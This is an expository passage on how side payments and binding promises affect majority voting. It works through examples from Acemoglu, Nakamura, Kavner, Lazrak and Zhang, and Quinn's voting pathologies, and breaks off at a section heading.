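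*Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) lists the usual assumptions of the Coase theorem: perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, no transaction costs, preferences that everyone knows, and rational parties. The paper's experiment suggests that perfect property rights have only a limited effect on efficiency. The other assumptions are hard to meet in a group decision, and two more conditions are easy to overlook.

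Without transferable utility, payments can still bring a group to its frontier, but the policy it chooses may depend on who has power or wealth. Carla and Dan's decision about the market hall, for example, depended on who held most of the money.

The bargain must also include everyone the decision affects. If the cheapest way to mend Edith's road is to dump the rubble in the next village, a deal among the three voters can be efficient for them and still harm people who had no chance to make an offer. Children and future residents have no chance to make an offer either.

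Bargaining must also cost less than the deal saves. Grace's deal with Edith and Frank saves 1/6 of a dollar, so if negotiating costs more than that, the three are better off not negotiating. *The Rule of Unanimity* uses such costs to explain why a rational person might accept majority rule. The more people who must agree, the longer they spend haggling. A voter who expects to be in the majority on some votes and in the minority on others may prefer losing a few votes without compensation to negotiating with everybody every time. Even a well-designed constitution will therefore permit some decisions that fail the Pareto test.

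Bargaining can also fail when people hide what they want, as Ann did when she claimed that A was worth 17 to her. But even people who know one another's preferences and can negotiate for free need some assurance that the others will keep their promises.

### Promises by people in power

The state can enforce most private contracts, but Acemoglu argues that it cannot do so for contracts to which it is a party. Whoever controls the state can break the agreement or change its terms, and no higher authority can prevent this. A political bargain could be safe without enforcement if the payment and the policy were exchanged at the same moment, but such bargains usually involve taxes, investments and benefits spread over many years.

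To isolate this problem, Acemoglu builds a model in which a ruler and the citizens can make any transfers they like. Each year the citizens decide how much to produce, and then the ruler decides how much to take. The citizens can also produce in ways he cannot tax, such as growing food in secret, but they produce less that way.

Suppose the citizens in the model can produce goods worth 100 by working in the open, using effort they value at 50. Working in secret leaves them with only 20 after subtracting their effort. The ruler can always take a separate income of 10 from natural resources. If the citizens expect him to take everything he can, they work in secret, so he gets 10 a year and they get 20.

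If the ruler took only 25 a year, the citizens would work in the open and keep 110 − 25 − 50 = 35, leaving each side 15 better off than now. But once the goods exist, the ruler can take all 110, and the citizens stay in hiding because they foresee this.

The citizens might instead pay the ruler to leave. He would accept a pension of 15 a year, since he now gets only 10, and they could then work in the open without fear. But once he has gone, they have no reason to keep paying, because he has given up the power to make them. Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem. In his model, an enforceable promise from either side would be enough to bring about full production. Without one, and if neither side takes past behaviour into account, both are stuck with the bad outcome even though they can transfer money.

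Reputation can help. Suppose the citizens will work in the open as long as the ruler keeps his promise, and in secret for ever after if he breaks it. Let β be what a unit of income next year is worth to him today. He keeps a promise to take only 25 if

25 / (1 − β) ≥ 110 + 10β / (1 − β)

The left side is the value of taking 25 a year forever, and the right side is the value of taking 110 now and 10 in every later year. The condition holds if β is at least 0.85. If the citizens let him take 40 a year, the most they would pay before going into hiding, 0.7 is enough. Letting him take more each year makes his promise more believable because he has more to lose by breaking it.

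If β is between about 0.63 and 0.7, the two sides can still keep a partial bargain, in which the citizens produce less so that there is less to grab. But each citizen would individually prefer to produce the full amount, and if they all did, the temptation to grab it would be too great. Acemoglu notes that a tax on additional income can discourage this extra production. Such a tax may be what sustains the bargain, even though it looks wasteful, but Acemoglu does not know how important this is in practice.

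Insecure rulers have less reason to keep a bargain, because they may not be in power to enjoy the future income. With β at 0.9 and a tax of 40, the full bargain collapses if the ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a rival exceeds about 22 per cent. But the risk of losing power can help sustain the bargain if citizens can remove a ruler *because* he broke his word. Suppose they can try this at almost no cost, and that a ruler who loses office also loses what he has just seized. An even chance of success then lowers the β needed for the full bargain from 0.7 to about 0.28.

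Acemoglu also offers evidence that societies keep inefficient policies. North and South Korea had about the same income per person in 1950, roughly $770 in the estimates he uses. By the end of the century, South Korea's was $12,152 and North Korea's was $1,183. He accepts that the North's leaders may have believed in their economic policies at first, but argues that by the 1980s or 1990s they could see the policies failing and kept them to protect their own position.

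Acemoglu's other main example is European colonialism. The colonial powers tended to set up institutions for extracting wealth where disease killed many settlers, but they built institutions that protected property where Europeans could settle safely. He cites estimates that Nigeria's income could eventually rise as much as sevenfold if its institutions were as good as Chile's.

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that societies reliably bargain their way to efficient policies, but weaker evidence about why societies fail to do so, since poor information or costly negotiations could also prevent a deal. Acemoglu acknowledges that other factors matter and that his model may not be the best way to represent the problem of commitment.

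His argument applies to voting because a majority can be in the ruler's position. It is weakest when a group makes a single, irreversible decision and a court can enforce the deal. Shareholders who approve a merger can complete the sale and make the payments on the same day, and a judge can enforce any remaining obligations. A national parliament has more trouble binding itself, because a later majority can usually repeal what an earlier one promised.

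In a referendum, as *Simple Majority Voting* points out, a secret ballot also prevents outsiders from checking whether people voted as they promised. Grace could avoid this problem by paying Edith and Frank only if the repairs don't pass. But unless the agreement also binds them in later years, they can propose the same repairs again and ask her for another payment.

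## Whether majority decisions are stable, with and without payments

Even if a court enforces every signed contract, a deal can fail before anyone signs it. Bob's offer of 13 each to Ann and Alex would make all three better off than proposal A, but he needs only one of their votes. He can do better by offering Alex slightly more and leaving Ann out, and Ann can then make Alex an offer of her own. The bidding has a natural end only if the core is nonempty, meaning there is an outcome that no coalition has both the power and a reason to leave.

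Without payments, an option is in the core of a majority vote if no majority prefers another option to it. In *Bargaining Sets of Majority Voting Games*, Holzman, Peleg and Sudhölter (2007) treat such a vote as a game with nontransferable utility and point out that its core is nonempty exactly when there is a weak Condorcet winner, an option that no other option beats. If the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent, every pairwise vote has a winner, so an unbeaten option beats all the others. The core then contains only the Condorcet winner, or is empty if there is none.

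With an even number of voters, ties can make the core larger. If two of four colleagues want to meet at eight and two want to meet at nine, both times are in the core, because neither pair has the majority needed to change the time.

Without payments, a majority choice between two options always has a stable result, because if a majority prefers A, nobody can assemble a majority for B. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, note that with two options, the members of a coalition can all gain only if they prefer the same option. Bob therefore has no ally against A.

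### How many options a rule can handle

With three options, a majority cycle can leave the core empty. In 1979, Kenjiro Nakamura showed how many options a voting rule can allow before its core can be empty. A coalition is "winning" if it has enough votes to pass a proposal, and a rule's Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. Nakamura's theorem, as stated in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2008), is that the core contains at least one option for every possible combination of preferences if and only if there are fewer options than the Nakamura number.

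In a cycle of three options, one winning coalition prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a. Anyone who belonged to all three would need to hold all three preferences, which is impossible for a person with a consistent ranking. So no such cycle can occur if every three winning coalitions share a member. When three winning coalitions have no member in common, each person is missing from at least one of them, and it is easy to find consistent rankings that produce a cycle.

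*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) gives an example with five voters and majority rule. Any two majorities overlap, but no voter belongs to all three of the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, so the Nakamura number is 3. Suppose voters 1 and 2 rank the options c, a, b, voter 3 ranks them a, b, c, and voters 4 and 5 rank them b, c, a. Then a beats b by 3 to 2, b beats c by 3 to 2, and c beats a by 4 to 1. Majority rule among five people can therefore guarantee a stable result for two options but not for three.

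If a proposal needs q votes out of n, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up. With nine voters and a quota of seven, this is 9/2, which rounds up to 5, so the rule guarantees a stable outcome with up to four options. With a quota of eight, it does so with up to eight. Under unanimity there is no limit, and Freixas and Kurz note that the same is true whenever a voter has a veto, because every winning coalition must include that voter.

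A high quota can produce deadlock. Kumabe and Mihara show that, unless someone has a veto, a rule can guarantee a stable choice among three or more options only if the voters can split so that neither side can win. When seven of nine votes are necessary and the voters split 5 to 4 between two options, both options are stable because neither side has enough votes to replace one with the other.

Nakamura's theorem addresses whether cycles can occur, but not how often they do. If Quinn's estimate that cycles arise in 1 to 5 per cent of elections is right, there is usually a Condorcet winner among three options.

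### What a committee does without a stable option

The committee with the plot of land had a cycle. Let us call its members Lily, Pete and Chris, after their favourites, the library, the park and the car park:

- Lily ranks library, park, car park.
- Pete ranks park, car park, library.
- Chris ranks car park, library, park.

The committee still has to choose something, and the choice may depend on the order of voting. Usher (2010), in *Bargaining and Voting*, considers a series of pairwise votes in which each winner faces the next option. If the committee votes on the library and the park first, the library wins and then loses to the car park. In a cycle of three, the option that enters last always wins, as long as people vote sincerely. Usher observes that parliaments usually hold the vote against the status quo last, so a cycle tends to leave things as they are.

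A majority might also hesitate to overturn a decision if another majority could then take away its gains. Holzman and colleagues study this weaker kind of stability, in which an objection counts only if nobody has a good enough counter-objection. By one standard definition, majority voting always has such a stable result with up to five options, but may have none with six or more.

Such a result may require somebody to give up utility that nobody else receives. The committee could choose the library after Lily has spent so much campaigning for it that she is no better off than she would be with the park. If Pete and Chris then propose the car park, Chris risks Pete switching to the park, which is Chris's last choice, because Lily would lose nothing by joining Pete. Holzman and colleagues suggest interpreting the lost utility as campaign contributions, since most legal systems allow people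 to spend money on a campaign but not to pay voters.

### Policies with several dimensions

People often vote on something that can vary continuously, such as a tax rate. If each person has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the farther they are from it, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative. Half the remaining voters want a lower rate and half want a higher one, so neither side can form a majority without the median voter. Usher concludes that this leaves voters nothing to bargain about.

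This changes when a bill has two dimensions. Usher's example is a health care bill that must settle both the quality of care and how heavily the taxes that pay for it fall on the rich. Each possible bill can be drawn as a point on a graph. Three legislators have ideal points that form a triangle, and each prefers bills closer to their own ideal. If a bill is not on the straight line between two legislators' ideal points, both gain by moving it towards that line. No bill can be on all three sides of the triangle, so two of the three legislators can always agree on another bill they both prefer.

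The exception is when one legislator's ideal point lies on the line between the other two, which makes that legislator a median voter. More generally, with an odd number of voters and at least two dimensions, a stable policy exists only if the ideal points balance around it so exactly that a small change in one person's views will usually destroy it. Saari's *The Generic Existence of a Core for q-Rules* relates the number of dimensions at which stability breaks down to the number of issues needed to lure supporters into a new coalition. A high quota makes such a coalition harder to form. According to a 1979 result by Joseph Greenberg, requiring more than two thirds of the votes guarantees a stable policy in two dimensions, given some standard assumptions about preferences.

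Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when no policy is stable, a suitable series of majority votes can take a group from any policy to any other, even to one that everybody likes less than some alternative. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026) cites this result and proves a contrasting one for an even number of voters. If their core is a single policy inside the range of possible policies, a suitable series of majority votes can reach it from any starting point.

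Both results assume that people vote sincerely each time. Usher points out that a majority who can see where the agenda is leading can agree on a bill and reject everything else. He considers bargaining indispensable because legislators must settle what is in a bill before they can vote on it. All three may prefer many bills to no bill, but he does not think theory can predict which one they will agree on.

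### Payments between Ann, Alex and Bob

When payments are possible, a coalition can leave an agreement if its members could get a higher total on their own. For Ann, Alex and Bob, the highest totals a majority can secure are 22 for Ann and Alex, who can pass A, and 0 for each of the other pairs, who can keep B. The highest total for all three is also 0. If a, x and b are the payoffs of Ann, Alex and Bob, an agreement is in the core only if

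a + x ≥ 22  
a + b ≥ 0  
x + b ≥ 0  
a + x + b = 0

Adding the three inequalities gives 2(a + x + b) ≥ 22, so the three people would need a total of at least 11. They have 0, so the core is empty, which means that some pair can do better than any agreement the three reach.

The bidding might go like this:

| Deal | Ann | Alex | Bob | Who gains from the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passes, no payments | 12 | 10 | −30 | |
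| B stays, Bob pays 13 to each | 13 | 13 | −26 | All three |
| B stays, Bob pays 14 to Alex only | 0 | 14 | −14 | Alex and Bob |
| A passes, Ann pays 5 to Alex | 7 | 15 | −30 | Ann and Alex |
| B stays, Bob pays 8 to Ann only | 8 | 0 | −8 | Ann and Bob |
| A passes, no payments | 12 | 10 | −30 | Ann and Alex |

After five changes they are back where they started, although everyone who agreed to a change gained from it.

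A was stable without payments, but payments make it possible for Bob to form a coalition with someone who wants the opposite result.

Payments can make even an efficient decision unstable. If A costs Bob 15 instead of 30, A has the higher total, 7. But Bob can pay Alex 11 to vote for B, which leaves Alex better off by 1 and Bob by 4. A is in the core only if it costs Bob 10 or less, because he then cannot gain by buying even the cheaper of the two votes.

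In a larger example from Usher, five members of a nine-person legislature support a bill and four oppose it, and each member values getting the preferred result at $100. Passing the bill is therefore worth $100 more in total than defeating it. But the opponents can together offer as much as $400 for one supporter's vote, and the supporter needs only a little over $100 to switch. Usher adds that if the other supporters then expect the bill to fail, each of them may accept a very small payment to vote against it.

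The trouble arises partly because, as Casella and colleagues point out, a vote has no value in itself, and its value to one person depends on who holds the other votes. Once Bob has bought Alex's vote, Ann's is worth nothing to him. A loaf of bread, by contrast, is just as filling no matter who buys the other loaves.

### Dividing a fixed sum

A group can have the same problem without side payments if it votes on how to divide money. In another of Usher's examples, five people decide by majority vote how to share 150 units of income. If they start with 30 each, three of them can vote for (50, 50, 50, 0, 0). The two who get nothing can then offer the first person a better deal, (60, 0, 0, 45, 45), which three people again prefer.

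For any division of the money among the five people, there is another that a majority prefers. At least one person receives a positive amount, and sharing that person's money among the other four makes all four better off. They have more than enough votes to pass the change. The core is therefore empty whatever the five people's characters or opinions, provided they all want more money. A cycle among three candidates, by contrast, arises only with certain combinations of preferences.

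Every division of the 150 units is nevertheless efficient. *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality* explains that once a group has divided the whole sum, no payment can make one member better off without making another worse off. The instability affects only who gets the money. Ann, Alex and Bob also risk making the wrong decision. Their bidding switches between A and B, and if it stops at A, they are 8 worse off in total than with B.

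Coalitions can last even when the core is empty. Usher suggests that the person whom the outsiders offer 60 might refuse for fear that the next proposal will be (0, 0, 50, 50, 50). Members of a majority have to recognise one another, agree on their shares and resist offers from the people they have excluded. Usher thinks this is easier for people who already have something in common, such as a religion. If he is right, the groups that overcome the instability may be the ones best able to exploit a minority.

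He therefore thinks that democracy needs some kinds of bargaining and is endangered by others. Compromise can benefit everyone when legislators have to agree on the details of a health care bill, but when they divide income person by person, a successful bargain within the majority impoverishes everyone else.

### Adding up the values in a majority cycle

Payments make it possible to rank the committee's three options by total value. Suppose its members would pay these amounts:

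| | Library | Park | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Pete | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Chris | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 16 | 12 |

Majority votes still cycle, but the park has the highest total, followed by the library and then the car park. If the committee is about to choose the car park, for example, Lily and Pete would gain 14 between them from a switch to the park. They could pay Chris more than the 10 he would lose and still be better off.

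Under majority rule, however, no agreement on the park is stable. Lily and Pete can secure 16 by choosing the park for themselves, Lily and Chris can secure 13 by choosing the library, and Pete and Chris can secure 12 by choosing the car park. To satisfy all three pairs, the members' payoffs would have to total at least 20.5, half of 16 + 13 + 12, but the park is worth only 16.

Suppose they choose the park without any payments, and Lily gets 6, Pete 10 and Chris nothing. Lily and Chris can then switch to the library, where Lily gets 10 and Chris 3. Pete could prevent this by paying them a little over 7 in total, but that would leave him with less than 3. If Lily kept at least 6, Pete and Chris would then have at most 10 between them, but they could get 12 from the car park.

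### Arrow's theorem and the value of money

The totals provide a consistent collective ranking, which is what Arrow's theorem says ordinary voting methods cannot always do. Arrow considered procedures that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He required four things:

- The procedure must give a consistent collective ranking for any combination of individual rankings.
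- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking must put x above y.
- The collective order of x and y must depend only on how each person ranks those two.
- No one person's preferences may always prevail.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all four conditions. Majority rule meets the last three but can produce cycles. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* describes his result as showing that the democratic rules he defined produce cycles for some combinations of preferences, unless the possible preferences are restricted.

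Nakamura's theorem concerns only whether there is an option that no winning coalition wants to replace, whereas Arrow's theorem concerns ranking all the options. A high quota can therefore ensure that such an option exists without producing a ranking that meets Arrow's conditions.

Total values cannot form a cycle, because numbers always have a consistent order. But they depend on how much each person would pay, which is information that Arrow excludes. Suppose Lily would pay 14 for the library instead of 10. Nobody's ranking changes, but the library's total rises to 17 and overtakes the park's. A procedure based only on rankings would give the same result in both cases.

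The method also requires quasi-linear utility. Without it, each option can beat the other, as with Carla and Dan's market hall. When Carla has £900, she can compensate Dan for the noise if the hall is built. But if the hall already exists and she has only £300, it is worth £150 to her, and Dan would pay up to £200 to be rid of the noise, so he can pay her £175 to close it.

Even with quasi-linear utility, a consistent ranking does not make majority decisions stable. Lily, Pete and Chris can all know that the park has the highest total value and still find no way to share it that every pair will accept.

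### When everyone must agree

Suppose instead that the committee needs a unanimous vote and that the plot will become a car park if the members don't agree. Without payments, Chris vetoes the other options and the total is 12. With payments, the park becomes possible, because Lily could pay Chris 5 and Pete could pay him 6. That would leave Lily with 1, Pete with 4 and Chris with 11, whereas the car park would give them 0, 2 and 10.

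This agreement is in the core. Two members can no longer choose an option on their own, so the most any pair can do is insist on the car park. Any division of the park's 16 is therefore stable if it gives Lily at least 0, Pete at least 2 and Chris at least 10, which leaves 4 for them to bargain over.

Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, studies votes in which participants first sign contracts for payments that fall due only if a particular option wins. His motivating example is a network of self-driving vehicles. An option wins if everyone ranks it first, and otherwise the default applies. A result is stable if no coalition can change its members' votes and promises so that at least one member gains and none loses. Kavner proves that a stable result always exists and that it always has the highest possible total value.

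He also gives a method for finding one. It starts with the default and works upwards through the options with higher totals, arranging payments so that each option is at least as good for everyone as the one below it. For the committee, the steps are:

1. The car park gives Lily 0, Pete 2 and Chris 10.
2. Lily promises 2 to Pete and 7 to Chris if the library wins. The library would then give them 1, 2 and 10.
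3. Lily promises Chris 4 and Pete promises him 6 if the park wins. The park would then give them 2, 4 and 10.

Everyone can now rank the park first. Lily never has to carry out her promises about the library, but without them she would still prefer the library, which would give her 10.

Chris gains nothing from this agreement compared with the car park. If Lily and Pete had promised him 11, one of them could reduce the promise by 1 and expect him to vote for the park anyway. Kavner assumes that people will join any agreement that leaves them no worse off, but he acknowledges that they might hold out for more. Suppose two people get nothing unless they agree on one of two plans. The first gives one person 1 and the other 1,000, while the second gives them 2 and 100 respectively. The person who would get 1 might refuse the first plan to get 2 from the second, although the other person would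 then get 900 less.

Stability in Kavner's result means only that no coalition can gain by changing its votes and contracts. The result does not guarantee that people are honest about what each option is worth to them, and a theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont shows that no general method can combine such honesty with efficiency and balanced payments.

Kavner proves a weaker result for other voting rules that treat all voters alike, never penalise an option for extra support and always choose a single winner. Under these rules, a stable result must have the highest total, since otherwise the whole group could agree on something better, but having the highest total does not guarantee stability.

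He does find a limit on what can overturn it. Suppose the contracts make everyone like the winning option at least as much as any other. A coalition that wants to switch to another option must make somebody better off, and the money for this can come from only two sources. That person may have promised to pay others if the alternative wins, and can cancel those promises. People who are indifferent between the two options may have made similar promises, and can redirect the money. The switch is impossible under any of these rules unless the two sources together exceed what the person would lose from it. Even then, it is possible under some rule but not necessarily under the one the group uses.

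Under majority rule, a coalition can also keep the winning option and stop paying for votes it does not need. For example, Bob can cancel his payment to Ann and still keep B with Alex's vote. Under a consensus rule, he would need both their votes.

### Promises that nobody can withdraw

Lazrak and Zhang show that majority decisions between two options can be stable with payments if people cannot easily break their promises to one another. In their model, a coalition may make new promises or increase old ones, but it may reduce a promise only if the recipient agrees.

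This rule stops the bidding between Ann, Alex and Bob. Suppose Bob promises 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex if B stays. He can no longer drop Ann to save money. Ann and Alex already get 22 between them, the most they could get from A, so they have no reason to switch to A. Bob gets −22, which is better than the −30 he would get if A passed.

If Bob loses only 15 from A, then A has the higher total, but Ann and Alex now have to pay him to protect it. Ann can promise Bob 5 and Alex can promise him 3 if A passes, which leaves Ann and Alex with a gain of 7 each and reduces Bob's loss to 7. Bob would then have to pay more than 7 for either vote, so buying one is no longer worthwhile. Legislators who already have enough votes may have a similar reason to offer concessions.

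Lazrak and Zhang prove that stable results exist in their model under a simple majority, a larger quota or unanimity, and that the option with the higher total always wins. They also find that the rule against withdrawing promises is essential, because without it, every possible result may leave someone acting alone able to gain by changing their own promises.

Parisi (2003) similarly argues that political bargaining in general has a unique and stable outcome if all voters can take part and their agreements are enforceable. In the case of Ann, Alex and Bob, Bob's offer to Ann would have to bind him from the moment he made it, before he could make a better deal with Alex. It would not be enough for a court to enforce the final contract.

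## Which voting failures come from the lack of payments

Ann, Alex and Bob needed both money and binding promises to reach a stable deal. Other groups of voters need only binding promises, or only a better ballot. *5 general voting pathologies* describes five recurring ways an election can produce a result that many voters have reason to regret: the dark horse, the lesser evil, the center squeeze, the chicken dilemma and the majority cycle.

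Quinn illustrates every failure except the cycle with imaginary voters who value each candidate on a scale from 0 to 9. He does not treat these numbers as money. To show what payments would change, we assume that each point is worth the same sum to everybody and that voters can pay one another in points.

### The dark horse

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France, gives candidates points for their places on each ballot. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

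In Quinn's example, 49 voters value A at 9, B at 1 and D at 0. Another 48 value B at 9, A at 1 and D at 0. The last three value D at 9, A at 1 and B at 0. If everyone votes honestly, A narrowly beats B. B's supporters can change that by ranking A below D, and A's supporters can retaliate by ranking B below D.

| Ballots | A | B | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 149 | 145 | 6 | A |
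| B's supporters rank A last | 101 | 145 | 54 | B |
| A's supporters also rank B last | 101 | 96 | 103 | D |

D wins although 97 of the 100 voters like D least. D's total value is 27, compared with 492 for A and 481 for B.

None of the 97 voters would need compensation to give up D. If both factions could make an enforceable promise to vote honestly, A would win. A is worth 9 to each of its supporters and 1 to each of B's, while D is worth nothing to any of them.

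Quinn considers this the closest of his examples to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. The example doesn't quite fit, because once A's supporters have decided to rank B last, B's supporters do better by voting honestly, which elects A instead of D. The danger is that each faction expects the other to back down. An enforceable promise by either faction to vote honestly would keep D out.

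Quinn also gives a version with three factions of 34, 33 and 33 voters and a fourth candidate, D, whom everyone likes least. If all three factions rank D second to hurt their rivals, D gets 200 points, and no other candidate can get more than 168.

A secret ballot makes promises about voting hard to enforce, so changing the voting method is the more practical solution. Quinn advises against the Borda count and any similar method that forces people to give points to D to oppose someone else.

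Ballots from Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives suggest how easily the tactic can misfire. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, calculate what would have happened under a Borda count with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. For every 100 voters, the Republican Nick Begich would have had 211.5 points, the Democrat Mary Peltola 200.5 and the Republican Sarah Palin 188. If Peltola supporters making up 12 per cent of the electorate had moved Begich from second place to last, Peltola would have won with 200.5 points to Palin's 200. If 13 per cent had done so, Palin would have won with 201.

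Based on the same scores, the trick works only if between 11 and 12.5 per cent of the electorate take part. Begich still wins if fewer do, and Palin, whom these voters like least, wins if more do.

### The lesser evil

Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. People who expect their favourite to lose may vote for the less bad of the two leading candidates instead. Quinn imagines an electorate in which everyone expects a contest between A and C:

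| Voters | A | B | C | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 8 | 0 | A |
| 36 | 8 | 9 | 0 | A |
| 24 | 0 | 9 | 8 | C |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 9 | C |
| Total value | 423 | 685 | 417 | |

A beats C by 51 votes to 49, and nobody votes for B. Yet 60 of the 100 voters like B best, 85 prefer B to A, and 75 prefer B to C.

The 60 could elect B by voting for their favourite, but switching is risky for some of them unless others join. If only the 36 who now vote for A switch to B, C wins with 49 votes, and the 36 get an outcome worth nothing to them instead of one worth 8. They would need at least seven of the 24 reluctant C voters to switch too, since seven would put B ahead of C by 43 to 42. An agreement to switch together would be enough, and so might an opinion poll that convinced people B could win.

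A ballot that lets people support more than one candidate also solves the problem. Under approval voting, voters approve as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If everyone approves the candidates they value above 5, B wins with 75 approvals, while A gets 51 and C gets 49.

Payments matter little here. The 15 voters who like A best would each lose 1 point if B replaced A, so the change is not a Pareto improvement. The other 85 would gain 277 points in total and could easily pay the 15 points needed to compensate them. But B can win without the consent of those 15 voters, so compensation would make the change fairer to them but no easier to achieve.

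Quinn thinks the trap leads, in the long run, to two parties with more reason to make each other look bad than to serve the public. He notes that most countries with plurality voting have somewhat more than two parties, so the pressure toward two parties can be resisted.

### The center squeeze

Instant runoff voting is a common alternative to plurality. Voters rank the candidates, and if nobody has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated and those ballots go to the voters' next choices. This repeats until someone has a majority.

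Quinn uses a simplified version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, with 1,000 voters. George W. Bush has 490 first choices, Al Gore 489 and Ralph Nader 21. After Nader is eliminated, Gore beats Bush 499 to 495, so Nader's supporters could safely rank him first.

Now suppose that 300 of Gore's supporters come to prefer Nader:

| Voters | Bush | Gore | Nader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
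| 100 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 89 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 310 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total value | 4,515 | 2,501 | 2,978 |

Rivals on both sides of Gore take most of the first choices and leave him with only 189, so the count eliminates him and Bush beats Nader by 590 to 410. But Gore is the Condorcet winner, because he would beat Nader by 679 to 321 and Bush by 499 to 495 in two-way votes.

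Nader's supporters could prevent this without money. If 67 of the 310 who like Gore second best ranked him first, the count would drop Nader instead, and Gore would win. A Condorcet method, which elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, would elect Gore without tactical voting. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) notes that many social choice theorists consider instant runoff flawed because it can fail to elect the Condorcet winner.

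By total value, however, Gore is the worst of the three and Bush the best. If Gore replaced Bush, some voters would gain 1,911 points and others would lose 3,925, so those who gained could not compensate those who lost. Payments would make it harder for Gore to win, even under a Condorcet method, because three of the 310 Nader supporters could tip the vote between Gore and Bush, and each of them values the two candidates only 1 point apart.

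Whether the center squeeze is a failure therefore depends on the standard. Someone who thinks the majority should prevail in every pairwise vote will blame the counting method, while someone who wants the highest total value will approve of the result and object to the Condorcet method. McCune and Wilson (*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, 2026) also point out that a Condorcet winner can have the lowest total utility.

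The totals depend heavily on how much voters value a compromise candidate. In Quinn's example, the 800 voters who rank Gore second value him at only 1. If they all valued him at 4, his total would be 4,901 and he would be the best choice by both standards.

### The chicken dilemma

In the next example, two similar candidates, A and B, need each other's supporters to defeat a third, C. A's 35 supporters value A at 9, B at 8 and C at 0. B's 25 supporters value B at 9, A at 8 and C at 0. The other 40 voters value C at 9 and both A and B at 0. The total values are 515 for A, 505 for B and 360 for C.

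Under approval voting, if everyone approves the candidates they value above 5, A and B tie with 60 approvals each and C has 40. Quinn compares this with the tie between Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr in 1800. If one supporter of A withdraws approval from B, A wins by 60 to 59. B's supporters can respond in the same way. Once more than 20 people on each side have done this, A and B both fall below 40 and C wins.

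Payments could settle which faction gives way. If A wins instead of B, A's supporters gain 35 points in total and B's supporters lose 25. A's supporters could therefore approve only A and pay B's supporters between 25 and 35 to approve both A and B. But the factions do not need money to avoid C. They could agree to approve both A and B and leave the tie to chance, which would be worth 8.5 on average to each of them.

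Payments also create a danger, because C's supporters can use them too. C is 11 votes short of a majority, so its supporters could pay 11 people 10 points each to approve only C. C would then have 51 approvals, and A and B would have 49 each. The 11 sellers would come out ahead, because they would lose at most 9 points each from C's victory. Each of C's supporters would pay 2.75 points toward the 110-point total and gain 9 from the victory. But the total value would be 360, compared with 515 if A won.

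The remaining 49 voters would lose at least 416 points from this deal, so they could outbid C's supporters, who would gain at most 360. But C's supporters could then approach 11 other people, and the bidding would have no natural end, just as it had none between Ann, Alex and Bob.

Different ballots can make the dilemma less severe. In 3-2-1 voting, which Quinn favours, voters rate each candidate "good", "OK" or "bad". The three candidates with the most "good" ratings become semifinalists, the two of them with the fewest "bad" ratings become finalists, and the finalist whom more voters rate above the other wins. If everyone in the example is honest, A beats B in the final. B's supporters can change this result only if at least 21 of the 25 rate A "bad", so a few defections don't affect the outcome or provoke others.

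Instant runoff removes the dilemma entirely. It eliminates B and transfers B's votes to A, who beats C by 60 to 40. But Quinn argues that any method that fully solves the chicken dilemma in this way must allow the center squeeze. A supporter of B who pretends to dislike A casts the same ballot as someone who really dislikes A, so the method cannot treat the two differently.

### Majority cycles and intense minorities

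Quinn describes his majority cycle with rankings alone: 34 voters rank A, B, C; 33 rank B, C, A; and 33 rank C, A, B. Any faction can secure its second choice by ranking it first. For example, if A's supporters all rank B first, B has 67 first choices. But as with Lily, Pete and Chris, some majority would still prefer another option, and neither a different ballot nor payments would make the result stable.

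A mild majority overriding an intense minority is the failure that depends most directly on the lack of payments, and Quinn's list omits it. Ann and Alex did this to Bob. Gore's victory over Bush under a Condorcet method would be another case, at least with Quinn's numbers, because 490 voters would lose 8 points each and most of the 499 on the other side would gain only 1.

Rankings are at best weak evidence of such cases. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, consider an electorate in which 60 per cent rank A, B, C and 40 per cent rank B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, but B wins the Borda count because B is never last and A is last for 40 per cent. They suggest that the minority may care more than the majority about the choice between A and B, because the minority places C between them.

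It may also show nothing of the kind. Here are two ways in which 100 voters with these rankings might value the candidates:

| | 60 voters: A, B, C | 40 voters: A, B, C | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense minority | 9, 8, 0 | 0, 9, 5 | 540 | 840 |
| Indifferent minority | 9, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 540 | 140 |

The Borda count elects B in both cases. With payments, the voters would have a reason to choose B only in the first case. Each minority voter could pay 3 points, which would give each majority voter 2. Each majority voter would then have 10 points instead of 9, and each minority voter would have 6 instead of 0. In the second case, the minority would gain a total of 80 points from B and the majority would lose 480, so the minority could not compensate the majority.

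An agreement about how to vote cannot replace compensation here, because the majority already gets A and would receive nothing for switching to B. A ballot that recorded how strongly voters felt might elect B if they filled it in honestly, but the 60 voters who prefer A would still be worse off.

### What survives different numbers

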